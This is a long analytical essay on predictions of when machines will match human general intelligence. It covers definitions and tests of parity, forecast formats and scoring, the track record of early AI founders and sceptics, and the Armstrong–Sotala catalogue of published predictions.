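# Forecasts of human-machine intelligence parity: how they were made, how they fared, and what an answer would tell us

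## What a parity forecast claims and how it can be checked

Human-machine intelligence parity is the point at which a machine equals humans in general intelligence, across the full range of mental tasks and not only at chess or translation. Many writers now call this point, or something near it, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Computer scientists have been predicting when parity will arrive since the mid-twentieth century. Economists, company founders and professional forecasters later joined them, and in December 2016 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question on whether parity would come before 2040. The date matters to legislatures deciding how fast to write rules, and to anyone who thinks such a machine could be dangerous and wants to know how much time there is to make it safe.

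Every parity forecast combines a test of parity with a statement about time. If either is missing or vague, nobody can later tell whether the forecaster was right. Forecasters have chosen very different tests, so two people who disagree about the year may be predicting different events.

### Tests of parity

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with the man. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of such games, points out that the figures in the often-quoted pass mark, 70% and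 five minutes, come from Turing's separate prediction about the end of the century.

The interrogator may ask about anything, from sonnets to chess, but cannot demand "practical demonstrations", so the test does not measure physical skill. Turing also conceded that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person. On this view, losing shows little about whether a machine is intelligent, although winning is good evidence that it is.

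Whether machines have already passed the Turing test depends on its rules. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen ran a randomised three-party version. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a persona. With the same researchers' best prompt, the older GPT-4 had passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. Temtsin suspects that short games explain the earlier successes. That may be so, but some of the difference from the 73% must come from GPT-4 being a weaker model.

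The result also depends on the judges, and people can fail for reasons other than a lack of general intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a pass in Finnish, cites earlier games in which even second-generation Finnish Somalis, raised in Finland, found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

An examination can test for parity without requiring a machine to pass as human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts psychologists' tests of people to ten domains of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. As of October 2025, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both were strong on knowledge but very weak on storing new long-term memories. This kind of examination measures general cognitive ability, but doesn't establish whether a system could do a job.

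Two other definitions compare machines with human workers. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has used both in its surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

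In the latest round of AI Impacts' survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 but of FAOL only by 2098, according to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). These answers seem inconsistent. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI.

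Nobody knows why. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the earlier paper, suggest that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may read FAOL as requiring adoption despite the instruction. That second misreading appears even in a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment. Still, adoption would have to be very slow to account for 56 years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it could do 90% of them.

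The last group of definitions is based on whether a machine could fill a human's economic role. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable almost anywhere "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

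Whether a system fulfils a forecast of "parity by 2035" can depend on which definition the forecast used. A hypothetical system with no body might do every desk job better than nine in ten of the professionals who hold it, at three times their wage, and be trained never to pass itself off as human. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. It would fail HLMI and FAOL, both because it could not wire a house and because it would cost more than the people it would replace. It would lose the imitation game as soon as an interrogator asked what it was. It would probably do very well on the examination, which does not take price into account.

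Forecasting sites try to prevent that by publishing resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes, no or ambiguous. Good criteria are hard to write for parity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions of AGI on whether an outsider could check them. It gives only a partial mark to the test in Levels of AGI, a framework that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, because the framework lists what a future benchmark would have to satisfy but doesn't supply one. The framework also leaves certification to its own authors. The Forecasting Research Institute resolves its question by a panel vote, based on whether more than half of the members agree that AGI exists. This gives a definite answer, but forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

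### Forms of forecast

The simplest parity forecast gives only a year. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it a year later. Even with a definition, a single year could mean the most likely year for parity, the year by which the forecaster thinks parity is as likely as not, or a date by which it is nearly certain.

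Probabilities remove that ambiguity. A forecaster can fix the year and give a probability ("40% by 2050") or fix the probability and give a year ("even odds by 2047"). A full distribution assigns a probability to every year, so the other forms can be derived from it.

For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The chance by a fixed year such as 2050 is therefore 40%, and the year by which the chance reaches 50% is about 2057, halfway between 2050 and 2065. The institute's headline date of 2050 is earlier because it assumes AGI arrives this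 century, which a reader looking for a single date could miss.

The two middle forms carry the same kind of information, but survey answers differ greatly depending on which one is used. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents fixed years and half fixed probabilities. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. The surveyors do not know which is more accurate. They fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and average the curves from both groups with equal weight.

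### Scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose four people forecast the same ten events, and seven occurred. Ana gave every event a 70% chance, Ben 50% and Carla 95%. Dev gave 90% to the seven that occurred and 10% to the other three.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if not. Each of Ana's seven hits scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each of her three misses scores 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

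| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (70% on all) | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Ben (50% on all) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Carla (95% on all) | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Dev (90% or 10%) | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated but scores far worse than Dev, who could tell which events would happen. Carla's overconfident forecasts score worse than Ben's noncommittal ones. The logarithmic score punishes confident errors more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1.

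Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes the chance is q but announces p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

### Why parity forecasts resist scoring

A forecast of "50% by 2040" gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not parity arrives in time, so the outcome cannot show whether the forecaster was any good. A forecast of 90% would score 0.01 if parity arrived in time and 0.81 if it did not, but even a miss would not refute it, because a calibrated forecaster expects one such miss in ten. Luck mostly cancels out over a hundred questions, but parity, on any one definition, happens only once. Asking more people does not help, because a thousand researchers who all say 50% by 2040 are forecasting the same event.

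Time also sorts the forecasts unevenly. As long as parity has not arrived, every forecast whose date has passed has failed by being too early, and every later one is still open. Nobody can yet have been caught naming too late a year. A tally of the settled forecasts will therefore show experts to be rash, and would do so even if most of those now waiting turn out to have been too cautious. (The imitation game is a partial exception. Anyone who expected machines to win a short game only in 2040 has already been too late.)

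In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's public scorecard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed eleven prominent predictions about AI. Six were still open, and the ledger's hit rate of 20% covers only the five that had closed, four of which were misses. The one hit was a prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much nearer target than parity.

A forecast given as a distribution is proved wrong more gradually than one given as a single date. Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without it, the 25% forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.06. The remaining probability is then spread over the later years, which moves the even-odds date from 2034 to about 2039, although Alexander has learned only that 2027 passed without such AI. A predicted date that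 keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, at least when the forecaster gave a distribution from the start.

### Experts and superforecasters

With so little to score, readers tend to judge forecasts by who made them, but surveys define "expert" differently. AI Impacts counts anyone who has recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Its *FAQ* reports that the project wrote to about 20,000 such people in 2023 and 15% took part, and it recommends treating their answers as rough estimates. Grace and colleagues note that these people are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees and AI policy researchers as separate groups, and compared them with the general public and a group of "highly accurate forecasters".

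That last group resembles the people other studies call superforecasters, whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as "skilled generalist forecasters". They qualify by measured accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years and often concern geopolitics, and they need no background in AI. Their scores are evidence of skill, which most AI researchers cannot offer, but it is uncertain how far that skill carries over to long-range questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

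## Predictions by the founders of AI and their successors

The mathematicians and programmers who founded artificial intelligence were the first to forecast parity. Later writers mostly quote them to show how wrong experts can be. These writers often shorten what the founders said, so judging the forecasts fairly requires the original wording and the reasoning behind it.

### Turing's fifty years

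Turing's forecast was more modest than its fame suggests. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage could play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Fooling three interrogators in ten would be enough. He also predicted, more vaguely, that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

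Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments, but he offered some arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He favoured the low end, supposed that visual impressions took up most of it, and concluded that 10⁹ digits would be enough for the imitation game, at least against a blind man. He did not see speed as an obstacle, because parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or about 1.1 billion digits, if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it.

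Computers reached the storage Turing forecast on time. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, roughly the working memory of a home computer in 2000. Programs that could meet his forecast took longer, and French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, wrote of "immense difficulties" still ahead. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced a pass after a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old boy fooled a third of the judges, which meets Turing's numerical threshold but little else. The GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 results that Jones and Bergen reported easily exceed the threshold. The forecast therefore came true between 14 and 25 years late, depending on which result one accepts. GPT-4.5 also almost certainly needs thousands of times the storage that Turing allowed.

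Some readers doubt that Turing meant to set a benchmark. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, stresses how playful Turing's paper is. That is a reasonable point about the game, but Turing's calculations about storage and programmers suggest that he took the date he predicted seriously.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell could base their predictions on working programs. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. On 14 November 1957, Simon presented his and Newell's paper *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) at a banquet of American operations researchers. He told them that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" such machines would handle the same range of problems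 as the human mind.

That sentence is the closest the talk comes to a parity forecast, and it has no date. Four narrower predictions followed, each for the next ten years. Eight years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted them and checked their progress in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The paper is still a good guide to the state of the field at the time.

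The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A chess player whose recollection appears in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* laughed on hearing it, knowing too much about chess to believe it. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves. AGIRecord, an online tracker of AI predictions, dates the computer's title to 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue won a match rather than the title, since the human championship does not admit computers. But Simon's exception does not excuse the missed deadline, because no program in 1967 was good enough to win the championship even if the rules had allowed it.

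Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The best candidate before the deadline came from Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, which found an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Dreyfus found the proof credited to Pappus, around AD 300, although the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had marvelled that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, and by 2026 AI systems had settled far more famous problems. This prediction therefore also came true about thirty years late, or later if the Robbins conjecture is too minor to count.

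The third prediction was that critics would accept computer-written music as having "considerable aesthetic value". They had not done so by 1967. Simon did not say which critics he meant or how much value was considerable, so nobody can say when the prediction later came true, if it has. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, puts this kind of imprecision first among the reasons old long-range forecasts are hard to score.

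The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Newell spent the rest of his career on this project. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell*, he increasingly worked on the inflexibility that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind, and was still working on it when he published *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1990. Most theories in psychology are still not programs, but psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information, which might generously count towards the part of the prediction about qualitative statements.

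### Simon, Good and Minsky on general intelligence

Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but he first published it in 1960. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that in context it is less clear that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in handling rough physical surroundings, in face-to-face services and in some non-routine problem-solving.

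That defence is only partly right. Comparative advantage concerns what each party does best relative to its other options. Suppose a machine can draft ten contracts while a lawyer drafts one, and mend two roofs while a roofer mends one. The machine is better at both jobs, but if machines are scarce, their owners will use them to draft contracts and leave the roofs to people. Simon could therefore believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have work. His forecast about jobs has held up fairly well, but his forecast about capability was wrong in 1980. As of December 2026 it still has not come true, because machines cannot do all the physical work that people do.

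I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted more than parity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

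Good also gave other dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives roughly 1972 to 1989. This guess assumed that such a brain would arrive within a century, which he considered more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, at a cost of 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or between about $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 he had changed the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

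Good estimated that the cerebral cortex has about five billion neurons, all working in parallel, and inferred that a machine to rival it would also have to be "ultraparallel". He thought the most likely design was a vast artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement. With well-chosen parameters, it would learn the meaning of words much as a child does, so nobody would have to solve the problems of semantics first. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole person. He also thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent at double the cost.

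The century ended without such a machine, and none exists now that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. As a probability, though, "more probable than not" risks very little. If Good meant 51%, the miss earns a Brier score of 0.26, against 0.25 for someone who had no idea. He was more confident, and more clearly wrong, about hardware: by 1980, he wrote, large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second. Processors of that speed went on sale in 2000. His description of the machine has lasted much better than his dates, since the strongest AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks on parallel hardware, trained partly by reinforcement and fluent in ordinary language. (He also suggested wiring the neurons together with tiny radio transmitters.)

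Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was cautious at first. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the prediction hard to refute. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation machines would have taken over all but a few "compartments of intellect", and that researchers would have "substantially solved" the problem of building artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the prediction failed. The part about compartments of intellect looks much closer to true in 2026.

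The best-known sentence attributed to Minsky may not be his. In November 1970, *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky immediately denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context.

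Minsky recalled holding a different view in 1970, which he credited to his colleague John McCarthy, that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, so we can't be sure what he thought in 1970. It seems best to leave the *Life* quotation out of any tally and rely on the 1967 prediction, which is in Minsky's own book and was clearly wrong.

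### Predictions still open

After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Even then some senior researchers were nervous. At a panel in 1984 Drew McDermott warned that inflated expectations might end in an "AI winter", and the market for expert systems did collapse a few years later.

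The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the next famous prediction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) took up Good's intelligence explosion and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. To fix the date, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. It did not happen before 2005. Whether it happens by 2030 depends a good deal on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. AI systems already beat the best people at some intellectual work, but Vinge considered superhumanity the essence of the matter and thought that without it we would merely have a glut of technical riches.

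Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur, gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass a demanding Turing test and so match human intelligence. He extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would equal the brain's, and backed the date with a bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Unlike the founders, he also made many shorter-range predictions. Nine volunteers later checked his 1999 predictions for 2009, allowing two extra years, and rated 27% true and another 15% weakly true. That is a respectable result for predictions that were often quite specific. Kurzweil rated himself far higher, counting 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one review.

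| Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: 70% mark in a five-minute game | About 2000 | Came true 14 to 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell: chess champion | 1967 | Came true 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1967 | Came true about 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1967 | Failed; no agreed test since |
| Simon and Newell: psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Failed; still not true |
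| Simon: any human work | 1980 | Failed; still not true |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Failed; still not true |
| Minsky: few compartments of intellect left | 1990s | Failed; much closer now |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level machine | 2029 | Open |

The predictions that came true late all had narrow targets. Every forecast of general intelligence that has fallen due has failed.

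### Did early success mislead the founders?

The usual explanation is that early programs did well on formal problems, such as logic and board games, and researchers took this as a sign that everything else would follow. There is direct evidence that Simon and Newell reasoned this way. In 1958 they cited their experience with logic and chess, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give the extra problem-solving power they needed. Many of their colleagues believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought.

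After the early success of the geometry program, Gelernter wrote in 1960 that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so. Machine translation researchers were also too optimistic. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that they solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was near, but those had been the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

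The founders of AI had hardly any success in chess to extrapolate from. Newell, Shaw and Simon had not finished debugging their chess program when they described it in 1958, and it went on to lose its few recorded games. Newell had written in 1955 that the mechanisms were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work.

The explanation doesn't fit Turing, because in 1950 there were no intelligent programs to be impressed by. He argued from storage, speed and programmers' output. The explanation partly fits Good (1962), who admired the same isosceles proof that Ashby did, while conceding that programs had not yet produced much really original thought. But Good based his dates and costs mainly on numbers of neurons and dollars. Vinge and Kurzweil extrapolated from hardware trends.

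These forecasters counted what they could measure: bits, neurons or solved theorems. They all assumed that the part they could not measure, knowing what to program or how to train a machine, would take a few decades at most. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, identified the gap in 1961. He said that a computer can imitate any machine that someone can describe exactly, but that nobody could describe the brain that way.

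### How the sceptics did

Dreyfus made one claim about the near future and another about what computers could ever do. The first was that early, dramatic success in AI was repeatedly followed by unexpected difficulties, and that the optimism of the time would be disappointed in the same way. He was right, and all of Simon and Newell's predictions missed their deadline. In 1966, a year after the RAND paper, an advisory committee found no useful machine translation of scientific text "in immediate prospect", and the US government cancelled its funding for the work.

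Dreyfus's second claim, which went much further, was that human thought relies on three abilities that programs leave out: using information at the fringe of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and held that two of them need these abilities, so significant progress in those two would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. As written, the claim is false, because digital computers now translate ordinary prose and cope with ambiguous questions.

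Muehlhauser is more generous and finds Dreyfus's critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. In his reading, Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. This reading has some merit, since programs made of hand-written rules never mastered language, and the networks that eventually did are a little more like brains. But those networks run on digital chips, which someone who relied on Dreyfus's wording would have expected to be impossible.

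Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's paper at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He pointed out that a program had already beaten Dreyfus at chess. His better argument was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. That argument has aged very well, but Papert's insistence that there was no stagnation has not, at least for general intelligence. During the 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem-solvers because the problem was so hard, and turned to specialised programs.

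The British mathematician James Lighthill made a similar assessment for his country's Science Research Council in 1973. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its workers had promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, the way the possibilities a program must search multiply as a problem grows. He also doubted colleagues who expected human-scale intelligence in the 1980s and superhuman intelligence by 2000, and he was right about those dates. He was also right to expect more from programs that drew on detailed human knowledge of one subject. By 1986, an expert system called R1 was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. His pessimism about general-purpose systems proved correct for decades and then wrong, but like Dreyfus, he had given no date by which to judge it.

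Shannon perhaps has the best forecasting record of anyone from the period. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated neurons for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he considered machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they came at all. In 1961 he had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine whose individual components have no easily described function, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. But he was too hopeful about heuristic programming, the rule-of-thumb approach that Simon favoured, and expected it to produce remarkable advances within ten or twenty years.

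### Were the famous failures typical?

Readers know these predictions largely because they failed. An editor who wants a cautionary example will pick Simon's forecast of twenty years over Shannon's "long way in the future". Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI give no date. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to write about it.

Not everyone shared the optimists' view. At a discussion in 1961, John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture was "almost completely false", and Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a machine from the mid-1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live to see it. A study group for the US Air Force was merely less optimistic. The psychologist J. C.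 R. Licklider reported in 1960 that the group did not expect machines to do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980.

Still, there is little evidence of a silent majority of sceptics. Muehlhauser looked for other AI scientists who were pessimistic before 1968 and found only Shannon. McCarthy, who later gave a range of "five to 500 years", reportedly founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. High hopes seem to have been common among the few people who led the field, and nobody polled the rest at the time. In a 1972 poll, only 27% of respondents expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years, but by then the first predicted dates had passed and some of the optimists may already have changed their minds.

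## A catalogue of published predictions and what it showed

To judge how well people usually predicted parity, we need the obscure predictions as well as the founders' famous failures. The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* and concluded that experts' dates contradicted one another and looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The contradictions are real, but the comparison with non-experts rests on a mistake, and the comparison with past failures shows much less than they thought.

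### How a statement became a year

Wang and Potter collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Their collection was broad and included philosophical arguments such as "computers can't think because they don't have bodies", according to *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012). Armstrong could infer a date for human-level AI from 95 of the entries, though very few gave a probability.

Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, which he called the median estimate. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2041" would become 2030. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a survey he used the median respondent's answer. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about machines a little short of human level or far beyond it, because both kinds were rare and about equally common.

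Under these rules, a small difference in wording can matter a lot. Armstrong had to judge from the context whether "within thirty years" meant a range, with a midpoint 15 years away, or a deadline 30 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, although the two speakers probably meant much the same thing. Armstrong released the data, and *AI timeline prediction data* invited readers to work out their own medians from a copy without his. He also kept in his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, but he counted it as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by it.

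### The main results

The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often disagreed by fifty years. When two experts differ by that much, at least one of them must be wrong by 25 years or more.

Even so, about a third of the predictions named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala counted 21 such dates among the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and 13 among the other 33 (39%). The usual explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but far enough away that nobody can prove it wrong during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that experts favour such dates.

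They gave more weight to the similarity between experts' and amateurs' predictions, which suggested to them that both groups arrived at their dates in similar ways. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and those had also set their dates a similar number of years ahead. Armstrong thought it "extraordinarily unlikely" that modern experts, if they were well informed, would produce the same distribution as their biased predecessors, and inferred that they were probably repeating the old errors.

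### Do people predict AI just before their own deaths?

Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the last years of their own lives. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Maes had reportedly gathered public predictions of uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, and found that every predicted date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly heard this story through the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

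Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of their dates. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, and some of those would have landed there by chance because the dates were spread over many decades. AI Impacts tested the law by correlating predictors' ages with how far off their dates were. If the law held, a thirty-year-old would name a date about fifty years off and a seventy-year-old a date about ten years off, producing a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

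The law therefore seems to be false for human-level AI. AI Impacts suggests that it could still hold for uploading, which might save the predictor's life in a way that human-level AI would not. This is plausible, but without Maes's data there is little reason to believe it.

### Why expertise may not help with dates

Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to distrust experts on this subject that does not depend on the catalogue. Psychologists, including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, have found that experts tend to do well when the same kind of problem comes up repeatedly and they soon learn whether they were right. It also helps if they can break a problem into parts and judge each part separately. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain sees the next day whether it rained, and has thousands of such days to learn from, but a computer scientist who predicts parity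 in thirty years may never find out whether the prediction was right. The computer scientist also cannot easily add up the time needed for each part of the work, because there is no agreed list of the parts. Of the conditions Armstrong and Sotala reviewed, the only one that clearly favoured AI predictions was that people expect some errors.

They distinguished between progress that takes a lot of work ("grind") and progress that needs a new idea ("insight"). People predict grind fairly well. Video games often come out late, but the announced dates are rarely absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to predict, and they asked how anyone would estimate the time left until a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem then more than 150 years old. Many people in the catalogue argued that human-level AI would arrive once computers matched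 the brain's processing power. This treats the whole problem as grind, and few of them gave any reason to think no new ideas were needed.

This argument is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it doesn't show the size or direction of the errors. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, and that the project had not investigated how bad "poor" performance is. Individual predictions must often be wrong by decades, since they differ by decades, but the collection could still be informative. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, unless experts are all too optimistic for the same reason.

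Armstrong and Sotala said that forecasters could do better by breaking the problem down, building explicit models and making shorter-range predictions that someone can check. Kurzweil was one of the few who had tried this.

### The misread column

An error found four years later invalidated the comparison of experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Both original authors agreed that they had misread the label.

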